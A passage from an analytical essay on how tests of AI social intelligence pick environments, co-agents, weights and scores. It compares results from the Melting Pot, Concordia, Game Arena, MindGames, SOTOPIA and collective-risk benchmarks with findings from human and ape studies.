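
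The third game is predator-prey, with agents evaluated only as predators after 1,500 training episodes. Under the individual reward, the predator that catches the prey gets 18. Under the team reward, all three predators split that equally. The random agent scores 0.064 and the four learners score between 0.079 and 0.083. Since a catch is worth 1 per step and an escape −1, the predators caught the prey in about 53% of episodes with the random agent and 54% with a learner. Differences this small give little basis for ranking the agents.

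The training results differ more between line-ups. The next table gives approximate average rewards when the evaluated agent's two fellow predators move at random.

| Prey | Evaluated agent is random | Evaluated agent is a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.08 or slightly less |

The learners beat the random agent when the prey moves at random, but do slightly worse than it when the prey is a learner. With two learning teammates, they also beat the random agent against a learning prey. The thesis presents this as evidence that social behaviour helps only among other social agents. That conclusion is too strong, because the learners also do better with two random teammates and a random prey.

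Surprisingly, the learning prey was also easier to catch than a random one. Three random predators caught it in about 55% of episodes, compared with 42% for a random prey. The learning prey probably hadn't learned to escape. Four agents on 16 cells can form up to 65,536 arrangements, and 1,500 episodes of six steps give only 9,000 chances to learn from them. The thesis suggests instead that a prey with a simple strategy is easier to predict, but that wouldn't help random predators, because they don't predict anything.

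### Combining the results

The thesis ranks the agents within each game, with 1 as the best, and averages the ranks. It doesn't average the rewards directly across games because the prisoner's dilemma rewards run from 0 to 9. Agents whose results are too close to separate share a rank. Predator-prey counts only as a mixed arrangement because it always has two teams.

| Agent | Everyone in one team | Everyone separate | Mixed teams |
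|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Selfish | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Communal | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Merciful | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Harmful | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The thesis concludes that the team-minded agents do best when everyone is in one team. But their average rank of 2.5 combines opposite results, since they lead in the prisoner's dilemma and trail the other learners in the six-cell space. Their overall lead also depends on including the random agent in the ranking. The random agent beats Selfish and Harmful in the prisoner's dilemma, which pushes them down a place, but it comes last in the six-cell space and affects nobody's rank there. If we rank only the four learners on the same results, they all have an average rank of 2.5.

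Rescaling the prisoner's dilemma rewards to run from −1 to 1 and then averaging the two games changes the result. Communal and Merciful each score 0.16, and Selfish and Harmful each score 0.05, whether or not the comparison includes the random agent.

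## How do current tests of AI systems fill in the parameters?

Anyone who scores an AI system among other agents has to choose environments, co-agents, slots and weights. Designers of current tests seldom describe these choices in the terms of the 2014 definition, so matching them to its parameters takes some interpretation. Doing so helps explain why the same model can lead one test of social or strategic ability and do badly in another.

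### Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games for reinforcement learning agents, comes close to the definition. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) divides each test into a substrate and a background population. The substrate corresponds to the environment μ and is the physical part of the game, such as the map, the objects and the rules for moving them. The background population supplies the co-agents. The agents under evaluation form the focal population.

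Developers may train their agents in the substrate, but the agents meet the background population only during the test, when they cannot learn. A good score therefore shows that an agent can deal with unfamiliar agents in a familiar environment.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the collection to over 50 substrates and 250 test scenarios. Its main score is the average reward of the focal players, called the focal per-capita return. The total reward of all players would not work as a score because it is always 0 in a zero-sum game.

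*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes one of the games, Clean Up, in which seven players compete for apples worth 1 point each. The orchard keeps producing apples only if some players work to renew it. Suppose five of the players are focal. If two of them do all the work and collect 10 apples each, while the other three collect 60 each, the score is (2 × 10 + 3 × 60) / 5 = 40. Five focal players who take turns working and collect 40 each get the same score, so the measure doesn't show how a group divides its work or its apples.

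The 2014 definition places one evaluated agent among co-agents that are the same for every agent evaluated. When several focal players come from the same training run, each also plays with others from that run, so agents trained by different methods have partly different co-agents.

### The choices in six tests

Most newer tests evaluate language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which agents negotiate and cooperate in text. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Kaggle, a Google company, where language models play chess, poker and Werewolf. *MINDGAMES* (2026) covers a competition with four games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies one game about a shared risk. In SOTOPIA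 (Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, 2023), two language models play characters who each have a goal in a conversation.

| Test | Environments | Slots and teams | Co-agents | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Over 50 substrates | 2 to 16 players | Agents that developers can't train against | Equal for each focal player | Average reward |
| Concordia contest | 5 kinds of social situation | Several players with their own interests | Organisers' characters, then other finalists | No stated preference between scenarios | Elo rating |
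| SOTOPIA | 450 role-playing tasks | 2 characters | Another language model | Equal for seven ratings | Average rating from a judge |
| Game Arena | Chess, poker, Werewolf | 2, 2 and 8 players; two teams in Werewolf | Other leading models | Equal numbers of games per pair in chess and poker | A separate ranking for each game |
| MindGames | Colonel Blotto, prisoner's dilemma, Codenames, Secret Mafia | 2, 3, 4 and 6 players; teams in the last two | Other entrants | Depend on who meets whom | Rating based on wins |
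| Collective-risk game | 1 game at 11 levels of risk | 6 players, no teams | Copies, scripted players or another model | Ten games per condition | Expected payoff |

Question-and-answer tests do not fit in the table because they have no co-agents to react to what the model says. In *ZenGen* (2026), for example, models answer four types of question about social situations, and each type counts equally toward the score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72%, ahead of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at 69%. Such a test can show whether a model understands a situation, but it would not qualify under the 2016 thesis, which requires every environment to have at least two slots.

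### Different co-agents in the Concordia contest

Twenty-five teams entered agents in the Concordia contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. In its five situations, workers decide whether to strike, merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the entries differed only in the code around it. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the resulting paper, which starts from Legg and Hutter's definition, with its wide range of environments, and adds a wide range of co-players.

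Smith and colleagues used two kinds of line-up. In resident mode, copies of the evaluated agent fill most of the slots and must sustain cooperation when a few outsiders join. In visitor mode, the evaluated agent is in the minority and must work out the others' conventions. Only visitor mode resembles the 2014 definition, which uses a fixed set of co-agents.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five clearly did better than a baseline called the rational agent. The small language model may explain some of the low scores, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

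The ranking is more informative because it changed with the co-agents. In the first phase of the evaluation, the agents met characters that the organisers had written and kept secret. The top five then played each other and the rational agent in a final.

| Agent | Elo with the organisers' characters (rank of 26) | Elo in the final (rank of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |
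| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
| rational_agent | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) |

The leader of the first phase, in2ai_megamind, finished last in the final, behind a baseline that had been 16th. In the first phase, Elo ratings implied that it would win only 53% of comparisons with taehun_cgcal, a lead so small that it could be due to chance. In the final, they implied that taehun_cgcal would win 68%. Three voting rules ranked in2ai_megamind fourth in the final instead of last, but all three ranked taehun_cgcal first.

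The co-agents are the most likely cause, although the scenarios may also have differed between phases. The organisers based their characters on common human patterns, such as naive altruism and stubbornness. An agent that handles these characters well may do worse among agents whose developers also want to win.

### Different games in Game Arena

Game Arena keeps the opponents nearly the same and changes the environment. In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. In poker, each pair plays 20,000 hands of Texas hold'em. The models play every sequence of hands twice, swapping cards the second time, to reduce the effect of luck in the deal.

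In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. By day, all the surviving players debate and vote on whom to expel. Among the villagers, the Seer can learn one player's role each night and the Doctor can protect one player. The models played 31,472 games. Their ratings, calculated with the equilibrium method of Liu and colleagues, are estimates of what each model contributes in each role.

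Eight models from February 2026 played all three games. The table gives their ranks among those eight.

| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.0 |
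| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.3 |

If poker, chess and Werewolf have equal weight, GPT-5.2 comes first, although it leads only in poker. If poker's weight falls below 2/7, or about 29%, Gemini 3 Pro comes first, no matter how the tester divides the rest between the other two games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues keep the rankings separate for now but plan a combined rating, which will require them to choose these weights.

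Gemini 3 Pro did badly in poker partly because it played too cautiously. It folded 44% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. In Werewolf, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak as the Seer, possibly because they struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* attributes the Gemini models' success in Werewolf to comparing what players say with how they vote, then building consensus. That may be right, but the rating depends only on which team won.

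Results in poker also depend on whether the reward is chips or matches won. Grok 4 came third of ten players by chips because it won heavily against weak opponents, but it won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most chips, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

One weak player can also raise everyone else's score. GPT-5 mini lost an average of 95 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per 100 hands. Each of the other models played a ninth of its hands against GPT-5 mini, so these losses added an average of about 10.5 to their scores. Gemini 3 Flash's profit was 5.5, so some of the winning models might have made a loss without GPT-5 mini in the population.

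The designers also used a language model to choose the rules of Werewolf. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of 500 games, helped by a simple strategy in which the Seer reveals itself and the Doctor protects it every night. The designers changed the rules until the villagers won 57%. Nothing suggests that using Gemini 3 Pro to adjust the rules is why it ranked first, but using another model might have led to different rules.

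### Winning and surviving in MindGames

In the MindGames competition, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. In its three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players talk in each round and then decide separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. At the end, whoever has the most points gets a reward of 1, and everyone else gets −1. Players who tie for first place all get 1.

This final reward removes much of the original dilemma. Three players who always cooperate tie and get 1 each, but so do three who always blame each other, even though they earn far fewer points. Cooperation still helps players get ahead, because two who cooperate with each other and blame the third will beat it unless it finds a partner of its own. The game therefore tests who can form an alliance, but the reward no longer shows whether the group avoided a shared loss.

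Opponents' mistakes affected other results. In the final stage, half the games of Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf, contained at least one invalid action, such as trying to protect a player who was already out of the game. In Codenames, a word game for two teams, 39% of games ended because a player gave an illegal clue. An agent could therefore move up the ranking by making valid moves while others failed. *MINDGAMES* acknowledges this problem and provides a fixed set of strong agents with low error rates, so that later entrants can face the same reliable co-agents.

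An agent's rating depends on who else takes part. The team In2AI entered the same 8-billion-parameter model in a division for small models and in an open division with no size limit. For the three games other than Secret Mafia, the model came first in both divisions, but its rating was 34.2 in the small-model division and 38.0 in the open division.

### Copies as co-agents

Many tests use self-play, which fills every slot with a copy of the evaluated model. The tester then doesn't have to choose a population, but using self-play can determine how models rank. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player that always cooperates scores higher than one that always defects if each meets only copies of itself, but lower if both play in an equal mixture of the two.

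Huynh and colleagues compared self-play with mixed groups over 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds, adding 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in every round. If the pool totals less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. The researchers varied the probability of this from 0 to 1. The group does best by contributing exactly 120 units, for example 20 from each player, when this probability is above 1/2, and by contributing nothing when it is below 1/2.

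| Model in self-play | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average payoff was 25.5. Grok 4.20 always reached the target, but its players kept contributing long after the pool was full, so they had little left. A tester who counted only successful groups would rank Grok 4.20 as tied for first.

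Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 per round and then nothing in the last round, which can make a group miss a target it would otherwise have met exactly. Suppose the evaluated model joins five players who contribute 20 each, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1/2.

| Evaluated model's contribution | Pool | Its expected payoff | Each co-agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually gives | 120 | 20 | 20 |
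| 18, as Qwen3-235B often gives | 118 | 11 | 10 |

The social intelligence score compares what different agents earn in the same slot with the same co-agents, and Gemini leads Qwen3-235B on this comparison by 20 to 11. Ranking players within the same game would put Qwen ahead, because it gets 11 and its co-agents get 10. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini players always did.

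Huynh and colleagues found a similar contrast when they used the measured payoffs to simulate agents that imitate others who earned more. Qwen3-235B did best in a population of six, where everyone plays in the same game. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at medium and high risk in a population of 30, where agents meet in many different groups.

The same problem can go unnoticed in two-player games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When they played an 8-billion-parameter model that usually blamed its partner, both sides ended up blaming each other. Testing each model only against its own copies could not have revealed this, although each pairing played only ten times per condition.

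Self-play scores are sometimes a fair guide to how well agents perform with other partners. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. This evidence is preliminary and covers only one pair of models. Reinforcement learning agents in Yokai, by contrast, depended heavily on the partners they had trained with.

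### Stated goals and numbers of rounds

The 2014 definition assumes that agents receive rewards as they play. A language model may learn about rewards only from its instructions, and Huynh and colleagues' standard instructions never stated the player's goal. Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk of catastrophe, when contributing only lowered their payoff. The researchers then reworded the instructions neutrally and added that only its own final payoff mattered to the player. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 20.0 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20 still gave 36.7. A low score under the standard instructions may therefore mean that a model was pursuing a goal other than maximizing its own payoff.

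This doesn't explain all the failures. Even when the goal was stated, most of the models contributed about the same at low risk as at high risk. Under the standard instructions, the models found the best possible response to scripted partners in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the best response was to give 20 units, which most of the models gave anyway.

The choice of how many rounds to play also has large effects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in 51,906 trials. The models did about equally well at coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time.

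A cooperation rate measures what an agent does, not what it earns, so it isn't a score in the definition's sense. Affonso used the same points as Axelrod (3 each if both players cooperate, or 5 for the player who blames and 0 for the other if only one does), so we can calculate how the final move affects the scores. If two players cooperate for nine rounds and one blames the other in the tenth, they finish with 32 and 27 points instead of 30 each, a gain of 0.2 per round for one and a loss of 0.3 for the other. If the game lasted 1,000 rounds, the same final move would gain only 0.002 per round, and in the definition's average over unlimited rounds the gain disappears.

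*CoopEval* (2026) reports that all its modern models blamed each other throughout in unmodified social dilemmas, which seems to contradict Affonso's result. The results probably differ because Affonso's models could respond to each other over many rounds, while the unmodified games had no mechanism to sustain cooperation. The models and instructions also differed, so comparing the two results can't establish the cause.

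### Judges in place of rewards

SOTOPIA combines 90 scenarios and 40 characters into 450 tasks. Conversations last up to 20 turns. According to *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025), the 70 tasks in SOTOPIA's harder version are those on which GPT-4 did worst. Many involve sharper conflicts between the characters' goals, but the hardest tasks for GPT-4 may not be the hardest for other models.

A language model then scores the conversation on seven scales: whether the character achieved its goal, improved the relationship, gained materially, learned something, stayed believable, kept its secrets and obeyed social rules. The overall score is the plain average of the seven, according to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026). A point for improving the relationship therefore counts as much as a point for achieving the goal.

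*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) gives ratings for thirteen models on 240 tasks. The table shows five of the models, with the average of all seven ratings in the last column.

| Model | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 2.17 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 1.99 | 4.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 2.22 | 4.26 |
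| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 2.38 | 4.25 |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 2.68 | 4.18 |

GPT-4o is far older than GPT-6 Astra, but its average is only 0.12 lower, and it has the highest relationship rating of the five models. If only the goal and relationship ratings counted, GPT-4o would overtake GPT-6 Astra if relationships had more than about 55% of the weight. The scale for obeying social rules has the same weight as the others but doesn't affect this ranking, because all five models got the best possible score on it, 0.00.

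The models may also differ more than the ratings suggest. The same study checked whether each conversation succeeded, and the success rates were further apart than the goal ratings. When nearly every model gets more than 9 out of 10, the judge has little room to separate them.

Training a model for one of the scales can lower its score on another. *SocialRL* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on the harder SOTOPIA tasks. With GPT-5.5 as its partner, the model scored 5.94 on goals, against 5.11 for a comparison method, but only 0.26 on relationship, against 2.30. Adding the two ratings puts the comparison method ahead, 7.41 to 6.20. The model's average goal score over all its partners was 7.07, so a reader who saw only the average would overestimate how well it did with GPT-5.5.

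Some evidence supports using judges. As *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) notes, the original SOTOPIA study found that GPT-4's ratings could stand in for human ones on some scales. *SocialGym* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with the results of games whose rewards a program can check. Over 4,588 episodes, the ranking of ten models by their average rating had a correlation of 0.98 with their Elo ranking in 18 competitive games. But the judge read the full record, including who won, so the agreement doesn't show that it could recognise good play without knowing the result, as it would need to in most real conversations, where no winner is declared.

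Like SOTOPIA, the Concordia contest used a language model to assign rewards. A judge is often the only practical option when success means persuading a friend or repairing a relationship. But using a judge adds a choice to those in the 2014 definition, which assumes that the rules set the rewards.

Some successors of SOTOPIA keep its judge but change the environment. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* links conversations into a long series. Over the series, the goal scores of models with a simple memory declined, while people continued to do well. *SocialVeil* (2026) adds barriers to communication. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides 240 scenarios with images, because most such tests use only text, which leaves out facial expressions, posture and gaze.

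### Games that models may already know

Chess, poker and the prisoner's dilemma have large literatures, which language models were probably trained on. In Game Arena, the models all favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence. The designers therefore added a version in which games start from 20 other popular positions. The ranking barely changed, so it doesn't depend on one familiar opening, but the 20 positions are well known too. In games with many illegal moves, most of those moves came in the second half, where memorised openings are of little help.

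Affonso disguised the prisoner's dilemma by calling the two actions J and F. A model could still recognise the game from its familiar payoffs, so it is hard to tell from the score whether the model is working out how its partner plays or recalling a standard strategy.

New scenarios offer better protection. The Concordia contest used 14 scenarios that entrants had not seen, and several entrants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios during development. These entrants may have unintentionally fitted their agents to particular situations or characters.

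Game Arena and MindGames publish complete records of their games, so developers can train later models on them. The fixed set of co-agents from MindGames is also public. It allows fair comparisons between entrants who face the same co-agents, but it also lets developers practise against them before the test.

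## Is social intelligence separate from general intelligence?

Under the 2014 definition, social and general intelligence overlap completely. Once the tester fixes the co-agents, a game with several agents becomes a single-agent environment with complicated behaviour, and a measure that covers every computable environment already includes it. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the two abilities go together in actual people, animals and programs.

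### Turning the other players into rules

Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the copier. We can replace the copier with a box that has two buttons, green for cooperating and red for blaming, and a light that shows what the copier would have done in the last round. The reward depends only on the agent's last two presses. The box starts as if the agent had just pressed green.

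| Previous press | Reward for green now | Reward for red now |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red | −1 | −1/3 |

Any sequence of presses earns the same as those moves would earn against the copier. For example, alternating between green and red averages 0 over a long run. An agent can work out the best policy without thinking about another player.

The same replacement works for any game and any fixed set of co-agents. The new environment contains the game's rules and the co-agents' policies. At each step, it gives the evaluated agent an observation, receives the agent's action, calculates the co-agents' actions, and returns a reward. Every sequence of observations and rewards has the same probability as in the original game, so the expected average reward is the same.

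If a computer program can describe the rules and the co-agents, the new environment they form belongs to the set that Legg and Hutter sum over, once its rewards are adjusted. They cap the total reward at 1, so we would have to rescale each reward to lie between 0 and 1 and give later rewards progressively less weight. This changes the score because early rounds matter more than they would in a long-run average.

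The main remaining difference between the two measures is how they weight environments. If a capable opponent adds 100 bits to an environment's description, Legg and Hutter's measure reduces that environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Under the social definition, a tester can give the same opponent half the total weight.

This argument doesn't rule out a separate social intelligence. Spatial, verbal and numerical tasks are also computable environments, so general intelligence includes those abilities in the same way. Psychologists still call two abilities separate if results on one poorly predict results on the other.

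### General intelligence as a special case

The inclusion also runs the other way. Definition 8 in the 2014 paper allows environments with a single slot, which leave no places for co-agents. The sums over slots and line-up patterns then have one term each, and the score becomes

Σ w_M(μ) × R(μ), summed over every environment μ in M.

With weights of 2^(−K(μ)), this is Legg and Hutter's measure, apart from its use of average instead of total reward.

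Insa Cabrera later required at least two slots, but a tester could meet that requirement by adding a slot whose occupant can neither see nor affect anything. The score would still measure solitary problem-solving. Detecting this requires checking whether co-agents make any difference, for example by measuring action or reward dependency.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want to "subtract" the problems for which general intelligence is enough. The box with two buttons shows why this is difficult. An agent with enough general ability can, in principle, treat any fixed co-agents as rules and learn them. "Enough" therefore has to mean some limited level of general ability, which the tester would have to choose.

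A more practical approach is to check whether solitary results predict social ones. In the thesis's six-cell space, the four Q-learning agents did almost equally well alone, but Merciful fell well behind the others in teams of two. Their solitary scores did not predict this gap. However, the agents differed only in what they tried to increase, so the gap reflects their goals and isn't evidence of a separate social skill.

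### Co-agents that learn or recognise the agent

The reduction to a single-agent environment still holds when co-agents learn during an episode, because a policy can depend on an agent's whole history and so already includes that learning. But if co-agents carry what they learn from one episode to the next, each new agent tested faces a different environment, and its score depends on the order of testing. To handle this, the tester can reset the co-agents each time or treat a whole series of episodes as one long environment.

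Co-agents may also recognise an agent from its behaviour, as the Southampton programs recognised one another by their opening moves. A single-agent environment can do the same, since it receives the same moves.

The reduction fails if the co-agents know which agent they are facing before the first move. Suppose a co-agent blames an unconditional cooperator from the first round, knowing it will never retaliate, but cooperates with the copier. Both evaluated agents cooperate in the first round, yet the unconditional cooperator gets −1 and the copier gets 1/3. No ordinary single-agent environment can produce this difference, because two agents that have behaved identically so far must have the same expected reward.

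The 2014 definition leaves out co-agents that respond to an agent's identity, because it allows only policies that depend on an agent's own observations, actions and rewards, and its rules respond to what agents do rather than who they are. This restriction matters because people often know one another by name or reputation. Self-play also falls outside the reduction, because changing the evaluated agent changes its co-agents too.

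### Tests that contain a copy of the agent

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe raised the practical objection that a test that samples environments at random will almost never include other intelligent agents, so it will miss social intelligence. They concluded that testers must add these agents deliberately. Their objection is compatible with the reduction, because the set of environments can include social ones even if random sampling almost never selects them.

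The early trial in which people did no better than Q-learning fits this objection but doesn't confirm it, because the lack of social behaviour is only one possible explanation. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) also mentions the simple patterns, the absence of noise, and that the test didn't adapt to the test-taker.

Samuel Allen Alexander argues in *Extended subdomains* that the problem affects any collection of simple tests, whatever the field. The enemies in an Atari game follow short scripts, and intelligent replacements would need programs far longer than the game itself. Similarly, a tester could have an image classifier learn to predict how an intelligent colleague would label pictures, which is arguably a social task, but the test would have to contain the colleague.

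The argument assumes that intelligent programs make up a negligible share of all programs of a given length. Alexander admits that someone could invent a programming language that violates this assumption by having a single character stand for an intelligent program, but considers the assumption plausible for natural programming languages.

Alexander also doubts that choosing co-agents at random, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had proposed, solves the problem. Agents with random code will almost never be intelligent, and generating intelligent ones seems nearly as hard as creating general AI. This objection is weaker now that testers can use capable language models as co-agents. Alexander's worry about bias still applies, because an opponent that runs on a large neural network may give an advantage to evaluated agents of the same type.

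Alexander solves this by letting the test simulate the agent taking it. Suppose F is a procedure that turns any agent, a, into a test, such as playing the game Super Breakout with a as the partner. Each of these tests is about as long as the game plus a's program. Alexander replaces them all with one extended test, F*, in which the partner is a copy of whichever agent takes the test. F* is only about as long as F, and agent a gets the same result on it as on F(a).

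The proof replaces the named agent with calls to an oracle, a component that outputs what the evaluated agent would do in any given situation. It assumes that programs with identical behaviour get identical results. If the agent is a computer program, the tester can provide the oracle by running the agent's source code a second time. An agent designed for ordinary tests can then take the extended test without changes. The method doesn't work for humans, because nobody can predict what a person would do in arbitrary situations.

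In one of Alexander's examples, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself. Each player sees the other's previous move, and their rewards are opposite. After every round, the copy trains on the result twice, while the agent trains only as it ordinarily would. The test takes about 10 or 20 lines of code, however capable the agent is.

The extra training is a response to the objection that playing with one's own clone isn't social. Alexander argues that agents act on their whole history, so a copy with different training may behave like a different individual. The Yokai results support this, since agents that learned by the same method did badly with partners from other training runs. Separate histories don't guarantee a difference, though. The Yokai players that GPT-6 Astra wrote in independent sessions worked well together.

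Alexander's construction solves the problem of length. A short test can now include a co-agent as able as the agent itself, and the tester doesn't have to measure that ability first. But the resulting scores may not rank agents sensibly. In rock-paper-scissors against an identically trained copy, every agent has an expected score of 0, because neither side has an advantage. If the copy gets extra training, a player that always chooses rock still scores 0, while an agent that benefits from training will tend to lose to its better-trained copy and so score lower than the player that learns nothing. The problem is smaller in cooperative games, since two good players of Super Breakout do better together than two bad ones.

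The method also doesn't test how an agent deals with other kinds of agents, and the tester must decide which extended tests are social. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose measuring self-reflection by an agent's weighted average performance over all suitably well-behaved extended environments. They reason that agents usually have to attend to whatever their rewards depend on, which in these environments includes their own hypothetical behaviour. Alexander suggests that averaging over only the social environments could measure social intelligence, but doesn't know how to identify them.

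### Children and apes

If social ability were just general ability applied to other agents, a species that did better on social problems should also do better on physical ones. Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what another individual sees or intends.

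The children and the chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68% of physical trials, and the orangutans in about 59%. The children succeeded in about 74% of social trials, but the two ape species in only 33% to 36%. This is good evidence against the idea that the children simply had more of a single general ability.

The study is weaker evidence that children are better at social problems in general, because the experimenters were human and so only the children were dealing with their own species. The primatologist Christophe Boesch made this criticism soon afterwards. In the terms of the 2014 definition, the study used a population of human co-agents. Chimpanzees might do better, and children worse, if the demonstrator were a chimpanzee.

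A difference between species also doesn't establish that social and physical abilities vary separately among individuals. Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010) using factor analysis, which looks for groups of tasks whose scores are correlated across individuals. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. Children also had separate factors for other physical tasks and for social tasks, while chimpanzees had a single factor covering both. Social ability may therefore be separate in one species and not in another.

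### Separating social from academic intelligence in people

Psychologists had looked for a separate social factor in humans for decades, with mixed results. In 1937, Robert Thorndike (Edward's son) and Saul Stein reviewed the George Washington University Social Intelligence Test and concluded that it relied heavily on skill with words and ideas. Differences in abstract intelligence could therefore hide any differences in social intelligence.

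Daniel Keating's *A Search for Social Intelligence* (1978) also gave little support to the idea that social intelligence is separate from academic intelligence. If the two were separate, tests of the same kind should have correlated more strongly with each other than with tests of the other kind, but on average they correlated less strongly. The academic tests also predicted how well people functioned socially better than the social tests did.

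Martin Ford and Marie Tisak got the opposite result in *A Further Search for Social Intelligence* (1983), a study of more than 600 high-school students. Grades and standardised test scores formed one factor, and measures of social competence formed another. The social measures included an interview and ratings by the students themselves, their classmates and their teachers. But Ford and Tisak measured the two abilities by different methods, so the difference between tests and ratings may explain some of the separation.

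An experiment closer to the 2014 definition measured people's effect on their teams' performance, rather than using written social tests or ratings by acquaintances. In *Team Players* (2021), Ben Weidmann and David Deming randomly assigned people to several teams and predicted each team's performance from its members' individual skills. Some people repeatedly made their teams do better than predicted. These "team players" scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, but their IQ was no different from other people's.

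The random assignment makes this strong evidence that people contribute something to teams beyond their individual skills. The lack of a link with IQ is less surprising, because the method had already removed the effect of individual skills, some of which probably depend on IQ. The experiment also measured only cooperation, and someone who improves every team may have no special advantage in a competitive game such as matching pennies.

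### Language models

For language models, the answer depends heavily on the test. Scores on Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench (2023), in which models rate how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions, correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But *Academically Intelligent LLMs Are Not Necessarily Socially Intelligent* (Ruoxi Xu and colleagues, 2024) found a relatively low correlation between the social and academic scores of 13 models. The models made many of their social mistakes by choosing superficially friendly answers.

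The choice of models could explain part of the disagreement. If a sample runs from very weak models to very strong ones, almost any two tests will rank them similarly. Among models of similar strength, small differences in training matter more, and the correlation between tests can disappear.

Comparing whole benchmarks also hides that a single question may need several abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question's demands on 18 scales, one of which covers social cognition and modelling other minds. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

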